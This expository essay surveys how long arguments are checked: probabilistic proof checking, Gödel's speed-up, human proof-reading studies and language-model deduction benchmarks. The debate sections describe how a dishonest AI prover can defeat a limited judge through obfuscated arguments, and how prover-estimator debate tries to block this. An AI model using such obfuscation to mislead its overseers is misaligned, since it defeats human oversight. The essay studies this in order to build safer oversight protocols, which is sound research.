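The format spreads every mistake across the whole text. Suppose the author encodes the proof as a polynomial of degree 100 and lists its values at 10,007 points, using arithmetic modulo the prime 10,007. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so changing one line of the proof changes about 99% of the list. A checker who compared one randomly chosen value with the correct list would almost certainly find a difference. The full theorem is harder because the checker has no correct list. It has to use random samples to test that the list comes from such a polynomial and that the polynomial encodes a valid proof.

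Only the checker has less work to do. The author still has to produce the whole proof and then rewrite it. A pass shows that a proof exists but not why the claim is true, and a failure doesn't show which line of the original was wrong. The method also needs exact rules about which steps are valid, and nobody knows how to rewrite an argument in ordinary English this way.

### Short statements with enormous proofs

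The length of a proof, which the discussion so far has taken as given, depends on the axioms. In his speed-up theorem, announced in 1936, Gödel stated that some short statements have only enormously long proofs under one set of axioms but have short proofs under a stronger set.

The following example uses the methods of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let N be 10¹⁰⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A fairly short sentence of arithmetic can mean "this sentence has no proof of fewer than N symbols from the usual axioms". If it had such a proof, the axioms would contradict themselves. So if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true, and any proof of it has at least N symbols. One such proof goes through every string of fewer than N symbols and confirms that none of them is a proof of the sentence.

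If we add an axiom stating that the usual axioms are consistent, the argument in the last paragraph becomes a proof that fits on a few pages. Gödel's theorem is more general. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement provable in both systems has a shortest proof of length n in the stronger system and of length at least f(n) in the weaker one.

Sentences like this are artificial, but everyday facts also have proofs of very different lengths in different systems. If n + 1 pigeons occupy n holes, two of them share a hole. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) notes that this is elementary for anyone who can count, but requires exponentially long proofs in some weak systems of logic, which can only combine statements such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 5". A chain that is too long to check may therefore have a short replacement. But each new axiom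 adds a base claim, and checking the steps that follow from it doesn't test whether it is true.

### Debate before a limited judge

A judge who can't read a whole chain might still be able to settle a dispute about it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AIs argue about an answer in front of a human judge and rewarding the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes such a debate about a large piece of code. One AI has written the code, and a second, the critic, tries to find fault with it. The critic says that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI goes through the function line by line and defends the value. The critic disputes a line that uses an outside library. The first AI quotes the library's documentation, and the critic replies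 that the documentation is for a different version from the one installed. The judge only has to look up which version is installed and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

The saving is large because each round can halve the disputed part. In a chain of a million steps, the author states the result at the midpoint, and the critic says whether the error comes before or after it. After 20 such rounds, one step is left for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP.

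Perfect play is a strong assumption, because the critic has to know where the error is. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described what happens when it doesn't, and called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In one of their examples, the author claims that a huge number x is prime, though it is actually the product of two large primes. The author divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. The critic can run a quick test showing that x is not prime, so both AIs know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take longer than either AI has, so the critic can only guess which range contains one. The author divides that range into ten and repeats the claim, until only one number is left and it doesn't divide x.

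The critic is like Makinson's author, who knows that her book contains a mistake but can't point to it. The judge therefore has no good rule for deciding who wins. If the author wins whenever the critic fails to locate an error, a dishonest author can win with an obfuscated argument. If the critic can win by insisting that there must be an error somewhere, she can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments also emerged naturally in earlier debate experiments.

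In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed one solution, which is to make the author write out the complete argument in steps that a human can judge. This gives up the main advantage of debate, that most of the argument can stay unwritten.

### Prover-estimator debate

Their newer protocol lets the critic, an estimator called Bob, be uncertain. Bob first gives a probability that the main claim is true. The prover, Alice, says whether this is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find a false one. These probabilities imply a new probability for the main claim, which may differ from his first. Alice gains points in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses as many if she predicted the opposite. She then picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process with it until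 they reach one that a human can judge directly.

In the prime number example, Bob is sure that x is not prime. He can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to, so he gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she will probably pick a range without any, and then Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. In the next round he divides the remaining 10% among ten smaller ranges, and his error falls to about 1 point. Alice therefore earns almost nothing by obfuscating.

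Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can limit her winnings in this way with only moderately more computation than she uses. Their proof constructs this Bob by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Nobody could run that procedure, since the true answers are what the debate is supposed to discover. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but in practice training would have to find him. The bound on Bob's computation also rises steeply with q, the number of subclaims per round, because it contains a factor of q × 2³ᵠ, which is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 11 billion for ten.

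An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for any ε, flipping each subclaim between true and false with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning that conclusion requires flipping a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

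A deductive chain is about as unstable as an argument can be. If a conclusion needs all three of its subclaims, flipping one at random always overturns it, although each subclaim has only a one in three chance of being flipped, so ρ is 3. If any two of three true subclaims are enough, ρ is 1.5. The number of debates needed to give training a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over ten rounds, the chain needs about 59,000 debates, as many as it has individual claims at the bottom, and the other argument needs about 58. The protocol therefore saves little or nothing on chains, though it does help with arguments of the kind Peirce compared to cables.

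When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects both sound and unsound arguments. This is safe but not very useful for mathematics, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for less exact ones. Even where the protocol works, it guarantees only that honesty is the better strategy on average, not that the judge gets each question right. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in its main theorem. The three people who found and fixed the mistake are co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026.

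### Learning to check

So far the judge has already been able to recognise a bad step, but a process reward model has to learn this from examples. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) worked out how many mistakes a checker must make while learning. The checker sees one chain at a time and predicts where the first error is, if there is one. An expert then reveals the correct verdict. The chains can come from any source, including a model that adapts to the checker's earlier verdicts.

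Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules for judging steps, and one of them always agrees with the expert. If a checker follows the majority of the rules that have always agreed with the expert so far, each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining, so it makes at most 9 mistakes. A checker that must never miss an error has to reject a step if even one remaining rule rejects it. A false alarm may then eliminate only that one rule, so in the worst case the checker raises 999 false alarms. The bound from Balcan and colleagues shows that allowing a few missed errors greatly reduces this number.

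| Missed errors allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds, with 1,000 rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 8 or more | 9 |

False alarms do less harm if the reasoner can try again. If every step must pass at the first attempt, false alarms make a chain's chance of passing fall exponentially with its length. If retries are allowed, a false alarm only requires one more attempt at the same step. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of writing 100 correct steps in a row is about 1 in 10³⁰. With a perfect checker and up to 20 attempts per step, that chance rises to 99.99%. Balcan and colleagues proved a version of this for learned checkers, in which the rate of missed errors determines how often a wrong chain gets through.

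The checker also has to learn from the chains its own verdicts lead to. If it learns only from recordings of a model working with an expert, an early false alarm can lead the model to write something unlike the recordings that contains an error the checker has never learned to catch.

Their result about retrying requires that every correct beginning can be continued to a correct end, so a "correct" step must make progress as well as be valid. All their guarantees depend on one of the candidate rules agreeing with the expert on every step. This is reasonable for formal proofs, since the kernel of a proof assistant is such a rule, but experts may not agree with each other about reasoning in ordinary language, where validity is often a matter of degree.

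## Experiments on people following and checking long arguments

To follow an argument, a person has to relate several things at once, make one inference after another and notice when an inference fails. Psychologists have mostly studied these abilities separately, using tasks that take a few minutes.

### How much fits into one step

A single step can be too hard for a person to follow if it relates too many things. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret charts of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a drug helps women more than men. In a three-way interaction, the difference in benefit between women and men depends on a third variable, such as age. People can't easily split such a problem into smaller ones, because they have to consider all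 the variables together.

People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions between variables than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), a blog post about the study, describes the participants as academics used to this kind of data. Their confidence also fell, according to a University of Queensland press release (2005), so they seem to have noticed that they were struggling. The release includes a warning that overloaded workers may simplify a task and leave something out. Someone checking a proof in this way might test a step against only some of its premises and miss an error.

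Memory has a similar limit. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan puts the capacity of young adults' central memory store at three to five meaningful items, though the items can be large. When people repeated the word "the" aloud to stop themselves rehearsing a list, they remembered about three units, whether each unit was a single word or a pair of words they had learned to treat as one. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) argue that reasoning is limited by how many variables a person can relate at once, rather than by how many items they can store. The chart experiment fits this view, since the charts displayed the data and people didn't have to memorise it.

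### More steps and more possibilities

Most steps in a proof relate only a few things, so the number of steps matters too. Suppose it is raining, the match is off if it rains, and the pub fills up if the match is off. Concluding that the pub fills up takes two uses of one simple rule. Braine, Reiser and Rumain (1984) proposed that people reason with a small set of such rules, and gave participants problems that needed different numbers of inferences. Problems that needed more inferences were generally harder, but the number of steps predicted difficulty better when each step was weighted according to the rule it used.

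Lance Rips developed a similar theory in *The Psychology of Proof* (1994). In his model, each rule has some probability of being available to the reasoner, who finds the proof only if every rule it needs is available. Multiplying these probabilities gives a formula much like (1 − e)^n, with a different e for each rule. But a failure here means the person doesn't find the proof, not that they accept a wrong step.

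Philip Johnson-Laird attributes the difficulty of a deduction to the number of possibilities a person has to keep in mind. Suppose Ann is in Leeds or Bob is in York, but not both, and Bob is in York or Cara is in Hull, but not both. Only two arrangements fit, because either only Bob is in the city named for him, or only Ann and Cara are in theirs. If "but not both" becomes "or both" in each statement, five arrangements fit. People do worse on problems of the second kind, even though the premises aren't any longer. The two theories often make similar predictions, because longer deductions tend to involve more possibilities. On either theory, the number of lines in an argument is only a rough guide to how hard it is to follow.

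Finding a proof can be hard even when it has only a few steps. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, cite a 1989 study in which 1,520 school geometry students tried to prove four theorems. Two of the theorems needed only one deduction beyond the given information, but 29% of the students proved none of the four, and only 30% proved three.

### Looking ahead in games

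Board games let researchers estimate how far ahead people think. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied people trying to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board, and fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by counting useful patterns, explores the most promising moves and replies, and drops branches that look bad. It also skips some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the model finds, counting both players' moves.

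Thirty people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their fitted planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of those points and fewer overlooked patterns for 46, so avoiding mistakes about nearby positions helped at least as much as looking further ahead. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile version who had each played at least 100 games.

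In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned deeper but played no better. Judging by the model, this was because they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of a longer search.

The model fits most people best with a depth of four to six moves, but this is probably too high. Players report looking fewer moves ahead, and earlier studies found lower numbers. The model often keeps searching after its choice is settled, whereas people stop. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell. The later moves are also imprecise, because random errors in the model's evaluations add up along each line of play. The evidence that depth rises with practice is stronger than the evidence for any particular depth.

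Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or looking ahead. The two may work together. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this helps these players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search deeper.

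*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) used a game in which each step of reasoning is about what other people will guess. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others have all worked that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, then 15 after another step, and so on down to zero. First guesses tend to cluster around 33 and 22, which corresponds to one or two steps.

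A guess of 22 in a large group doesn't show that a player can't reason further. Someone who could follow the argument all the way to zero, but expects everyone else to stop at 33, should guess 22. In the two-player version, such expectations don't matter, because two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so zero can't lose. When researchers compared this version with larger games, they found that players moved towards zero mainly by adapting to what others had chosen, rather than by working it out for themselves. Limited reasoning therefore seems to be part of the reason people guess above zero.

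### Reading a short proof

Checking a written proof differs from planning moves because the steps are already on the page. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock asked 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University to judge six short arguments on a screen. There was no time limit, and a camera tracked the participants' eyes. The first four arguments were attempted proofs that if 3 divides n², it also divides n.

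| Argument | Weak point | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treats (3n + 1)² as divisible by 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | Awkwardly written | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Jumps to the conclusion without a reason | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | Assumes the conclusion at the start | 0 | 11 |
| 5 | Leaves definitions and a limit unexplained | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | Relies on a false claim about primes | 0 | 8 |

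Arguments 1, 4 and 6 contain clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected them every time, but the students accepted them in 28 of 54 judgements, or 52%. One line of argument 6 is the false claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. The rest of the argument follows correctly, so a reader who checked only how the lines fit together could easily accept it.

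The mathematicians didn't take significantly longer than the students, but they moved their eyes between lines more often, an average of 79 times per proof against 53 for the students. Most of the extra movements went back and forth between neighbouring lines. In argument 6, the mathematicians went back and forth much more often when a line needed a reason that the author hadn't written down. Inglis and Alcock infer that they were looking for the missing reasons. The students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, against 45% for the mathematicians, although the logic of the arguments was mostly in the words.

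People can judge a proof correctly without checking it well. Weber (2008) cites an experiment in which six of 13 students rejected a flawed proof, but only two of the six had good reasons. When Weber watched eight mathematicians check proofs, some tested a doubtful step on examples or found an informal argument for it, without deducing it fully. Such checks can convince a reader of a true step, but they can't show that the proof's author had a valid reason for it.

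The mathematicians disagreed about arguments 2, 3 and 5, perhaps because some of them missed problems that others saw. But some of their objections concerned what an author may leave out. One said that argument 5 was "probably valid", but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger study, in which 109 mathematicians judged one calculus argument and again disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and the mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had only overlooked a problem, pointing it out should have persuaded more of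 them, so differing standards are the likelier explanation.

Later evidence suggests that such disagreements are not typical. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed 94 mathematicians five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but mostly agreed about the ordinary proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) give figures that are apparently from the same study, with 62% and 39% support for the two unusual arguments and over 98% agreement on the other three. So experts usually agree about ordinary short proofs, but they can disagree when an argument leaves a lot unsaid or uses an unusual method. This makes false alarms harder to count, because a step that one reader rejects may be acceptable by another's standard.

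### Refereeing over weeks and months

The mathematicians at Loughborough spent roughly two minutes on each argument. In an experiment like this, researchers can measure which mistakes people miss because they know where the mistakes are. But the results don't show how well somebody checks a 50-page paper, where the reader may get tired or skip parts, but can also come back the next day, test an example or write to the author. Studies of refereeing cover papers of that length, but the researchers have no list of the errors in each paper, so they can't tell what share the referees missed. Planting known errors in research-length papers would help fill this gap, but none of the studies described here did that.

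Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians, who described relying on other people's authority, reading line by line and looking at how the main parts fit together. For a follow-up with the same title (2014), the two researchers surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading US departments. Most said they commonly read published proofs for insight, not to check them, and considered the reputation of the author and journal. Their answers about refereeing were substantially different. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) summarizes 54 responses and reports that some referees check every detail and some trust certain authors. In another survey it cites, only about half of 13 journal editors expected referees to check all the details.

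People's accounts of how they read may be inaccurate. Mathematicians in Weber's earlier study said they first skim a proof to see its structure, but those at Loughborough didn't reach the last line until about halfway through their reading time. One said she usually skims first, but her eye movements showed otherwise. The arguments may have been too short to need skimming. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, also found that eye movements hardly differed between people told to check a proof and people told to understand it. This seems to conflict with the survey, though people may read research papers differently.

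Greiffenhagen's own study is the most detailed. He conducted 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and collected 100 technical reports by referees. The interviewees said that checking a paper takes eight to ten hours on average, but 50 hours is not unusual for some of them, and one remembered spending about six weeks on one paper. Because the work takes so long, most journals ask only one referee to do it.

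Referees usually look for the few difficult steps in a proof and check those closely, rather than reading line by line. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from his own attempts at the problem that the crucial step had to be there. Referees also look closely at results that seem too strong for the methods, and at passages where the writing suddenly gets less careful. They often skip whatever seems plausible. One referee, who had found the first part of a 34-page paper excellent, admitted to taking the second part on trust because it seemed so plausible.

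This is a sensible way to use limited time if errors are most common in the difficult places. But the author and the referee may find the same false step plausible, and then neither looks at it closely. Trust in the author can also make referees less careful. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on who had supposedly written them. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that referees read well-known authors less closely, at least when those authors write about their own speciality.

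Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often they find a gap, a place where they can't see how one line leads to the next. Usually the author can fill it, but sometimes the attempt exposes a real error. Occasionally the author still believes the proof is right, the referee doesn't, and neither can prove the other wrong. Other mistakes are found only after refereeing, often when the authors or other mathematicians try to use the result, so an error in a paper that nobody uses may never be found.

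### How people get past these limits

Writing steps down, as Descartes advised, removes the need to remember them and lets someone else check them. It doesn't make an individual inference more reliable, and it adds a chance of copying something wrongly. Its main benefit is that it can split one step that is too complicated into many simple ones, which Halford, Wilson and Phillips call segmentation. For example, a chart of a five-way interaction between two-valued variables shows 32 averages. Someone with a pencil can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left, which takes 31 subtractions. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 73% chance that all of them are right. People who try to see the whole interaction at once do no better than chance.

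People also pack many steps into one concept or lemma, a smaller result that they prove once and then use as a single step. Suppose a lemma takes 20 steps to prove and a longer proof needs it in ten places. Writing out the reasoning each time would take 200 steps, but proving the lemma once and citing it ten times takes 30. At a 1% error rate per step, the chance that every step is right rises from 13% to 74%. But a mistake in the lemma undermines all ten places where the proof uses it. It is also easy to forget a lemma's conditions and, for instance, apply a result about positive numbers to a negative one. Halford, Wilson and Phillips point out that packing variables into one concept hides the relations between them. A driver can think of speed as a single number, but has to unpack it into distance and time to work out how long a longer route will take.

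Dividing the work lets people check an argument that none of them has time to read in full, but it doesn't by itself make the checking more thorough. If a paper contains one error, and every referee catches 90% of the errors they read, ten referees who each read a tenth of the paper have the same 10% chance of missing it as one referee who reads everything. Two referees who both read everything would miss it 1% of the time, provided they don't tend to overlook the same things. Dividing a proof also creates joins, where one person relies on what another has shown. If ten parts have nine joins between them, and each join has a 1% chance of a misunderstanding, the chance of at least one misunderstanding is about 9%.

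Mathematicians divide work on a much larger scale whenever they build on one another's papers. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees recalled watching a student present his doctoral result and noticing that it couldn't be true. The student had checked all his own calculations, and they were correct, but he had relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

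## Experiments on language models deriving conclusions over more steps

Researchers can test a language model on thousands of deductions of exactly known depth, far more than a human volunteer could work through. Early tests used short chains. *Examining the Emergence of Deductive Reasoning in Generative Language Models* (Belcak, Lanzendörfer and Wattenhofer, 2023) tested models on yes-or-no questions that needed at most three deductions, and the models had to answer in one word without writing any reasoning. Most did little better than chance at every depth, so their accuracy could hardly fall as steps were added. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, fell from 76% on questions that needed no deduction to 62% on the deepest set.

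### Deductions up to 22 levels deep

In October 2026, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim tested much longer chains of deduction in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Their test, ProLong, has 2,400 questions in Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of facts and if–then rules. In one of their small examples, an employee may use a computer system if she has completed training and has approval for that system. Approval requires an authorised system and a verified employee, verification requires a background check, and the background check requires a confirmed identity. The facts are that Alice has completed training and confirmed her identity, and that the HR portal is an authorised system. Whether Alice may use the HR portal is a question of depth 4, because it takes four rules to get from the question to the fact about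 her identity.

The test lists its lines in random order and uses meaningless symbols instead of words, so general knowledge doesn't help. Each conclusion follows from only one rule, so the model never has to choose between rules or back out of a dead end. Half of the questions have a proof and the other half lack one necessary fact, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

All eight models, released between February and April 2026, were nearly perfect on shallow questions. Beyond depth 10, most approached 50% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-5.5 until depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. A Prolog interpreter, a program that applies the rules mechanically, answers the largest questions in about half a second.

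Most rules in these proofs have several conditions, and each condition can need its own chain, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple chains. The median program has 95 rules at depth 10, 666 at depth 16 and about 2,400 at depth 22, and a proof needs all of them. A reasoner who misapplied 1% of rules would complete 80% of unbranched chains of depth 22, but only 38% of ProLong's proofs at depth 10. The results therefore show that most models struggle with about a hundred inferences from a shuffled list, and GPT-5.5 with roughly a thousand, but not that ten inferences in a row are too many for most models.

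The models also can't have written out the deepest proofs. The program alone takes about 62,000 tokens at depth 22, yet GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two others wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, or about eight per rule. They must have skipped the rest of the work or done it without writing it down. Most models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, barely enough for a complete proof, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a larger limit might raise the scores. The Qwen3.5 models, by contrast, often used up their 82,000 tokens without reaching an answer, even at depth 10, where the program takes only about 2,500.

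### Right answers without the right reason

As the questions got deeper, most models answered "unprovable" more often. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave that answer to 97 of the 100 provable questions and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. A model that answers "unprovable" to nearly every question is still right about half the time, because half the questions are unprovable.

One can test whether a model has really found that a conclusion is unprovable by looking at which fact it says is missing. GPT-5.5 gave 84 correct "unprovable" answers at depth 22:

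| Reason given by GPT-5.5 | Answers |
|---|---|
| The fact that was actually missing | 34 |
| Another fact, which the program did support | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete argument | 15 |
| None | 14 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the missing fact in only 11% of its correct rejections. The figures for GPT-5.5 are less certain, because OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the summary may omit a fact the model found. GPT-5.5 also did the sorting, and the researchers checked 10% of it by hand. Still, these models clearly completed the deduction less often than their accuracy suggests. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable question, it typically started correctly and then declared that a fact was missing when the program contained it.

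### Longer texts and deeper proofs

Deeper questions in ProLong come with longer programs, so a model might fail because it has more to read rather than more to deduce. To separate these two causes, Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about conclusions at several depths in each. In the access example, they would also ask whether Alice is verified, a conclusion at depth 2. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models.

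| Depth | Accuracy, program grows with depth | Median tokens | Accuracy, same programs throughout | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 133 | 86% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99% | 197 | 83% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 98% | 351 | 77% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 90% | 690 | 77% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84% | 1,329 | 75% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 70% | 2,543 | 68% | 2,604 |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether a particular fact is on the list, but lengthening the list still lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. Within the longer programs, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered accuracy by another 17 points, so both kinds of difficulty matter to a similar extent. The experiment separates the amount of reading from the amount of deduction, but deeper questions also use more of the program's rules, so it doesn't show whether depth would matter if the number of deductions stayed the same. It also stops at depth 10 and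 doesn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't explain why those two models failed later.

### Chains without branches

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don’t*, came closer to testing depth alone. They gave models a shuffled list of links between numbers, such as "5 leads to 9", and asked for the path from one number to another. In the simplest version, each number leads to only one other, so the model only has to keep finding the next link. The paths had between 2 and 1,536 links. Accuracy still fell quickly on long paths for every model they tested this way, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

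When the list gave the links in the right order, all the models were nearly perfect, so they could write out very long paths. The reasoning models also rarely reached their output limit on the shuffled lists. Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models lack reasoning ability. But a model can solve an ordered list largely by copying it, so the results better fit the narrower conclusion that the models failed at the repeated search for the right premise in a long text.

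The researchers also read 20 of R1's attempts at harder, branching problems in which it wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15, R1 overlooked a link that was on the list. In one of these, it wrote that the link from 860 to 227 "is not listed". R1 missed one of the branches at the start in 5 attempts and invented a link in 2. After the first mistake, it generally reasoned correctly from the wrong place, so most of what followed was propagated error. A year later, GPT-5.5 made the same kind of mistake on ProLong, but after many more correct steps.

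Branches made the task harder. The full o3 model, from April 2025, found 10% of paths when it had to look 300 or 512 links ahead to choose between two branches, and none when there were more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues then turned the links into sentences about a person with made-up attributes and asked only for the next step of the proof. Accuracy began to fall sharply when models had to look between 10 and 64 steps ahead. It levelled off at about one half with two branches and about a quarter with four, as guessing would give.

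Few everyday questions require looking 100 links ahead. In most of the real networks of facts examined, questions that did were among the hardest 1%. But half of the written proofs in one large collection run to more than about 16 lines.

### The dispute over puzzles

Researchers have argued most about a set of puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

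Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, did about as well on small puzzles as models without one, and better on medium puzzles. Both kinds scored zero on large puzzles. Near the size at which their scores fell to zero, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt included the solution method, so that the models only had to carry it out, they still failed at about the same size.

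*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, June 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. It is plainly right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the Apple researchers counted every failure to do so as a failure of reasoning. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated some of the tests, the puzzle can be solved exactly when the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of people the boat holds. Three pairs can therefore cross in a boat that holds two, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this version too, after about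 four of the 11 moves.

Lawsen's other objection, that the models ran out of tokens, is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. Most models collapsed before nine disks, where the solution takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop, quoting one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. Stopping early also can't explain wrong moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle before its first error, but fewer than 50 in the twelve-disk one.

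Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and the programs were nearly always correct, though in only a few trials. So the models could write out the method but failed to carry it out themselves. Having software carry out steps helps in other tasks too. In tests from June 2026, Guo compared models working alone with models that could delegate steps to a tool. On a test called PermutationProbe, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88% on the shallowest problems to 7% on the deepest when it worked alone, and from 94% to 82% with the tool. On a task based on software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30% alone and 91% with the tool.

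### Whether writing out the reasoning helps

In theory, writing out a chain of reasoning lets a transformer solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass. One small study, *When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite effect. It tested GPT-5 on logic questions of known depth, asking for either the answer alone or reasoning followed by an answer.

| Depth | Answer only | With written reasoning |
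|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 0% |

These figures probably don't measure reasoning. The questions have only two or three possible answers, so guessing would score at least a third, and a model would have to be consistently wrong to score zero. More likely, the scoring software, which reduced each reply to a single label, mislabelled the longer replies. Ikramullah and colleagues don't report checking for this. Two of their other models scored zero on these questions with either prompt, and there were only 100 questions across all depths. GPT-5 may also have reasoned before answering even when the prompt asked for the answer alone.

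A larger experiment found a big effect in the expected direction. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then a sequence of words whose numbers they had to add up. The task needs no planning, so it measures only how reliably a model carries out a known procedure. Without written reasoning, even the largest models couldn't add more than about six numbers at once. With it, the best models could add hundreds or thousands. The table shows results from September 2025, with the error rate per step that each result implies if errors are equally likely at every step.

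| Model | Most numbers added with at least 80% accuracy | Implied step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

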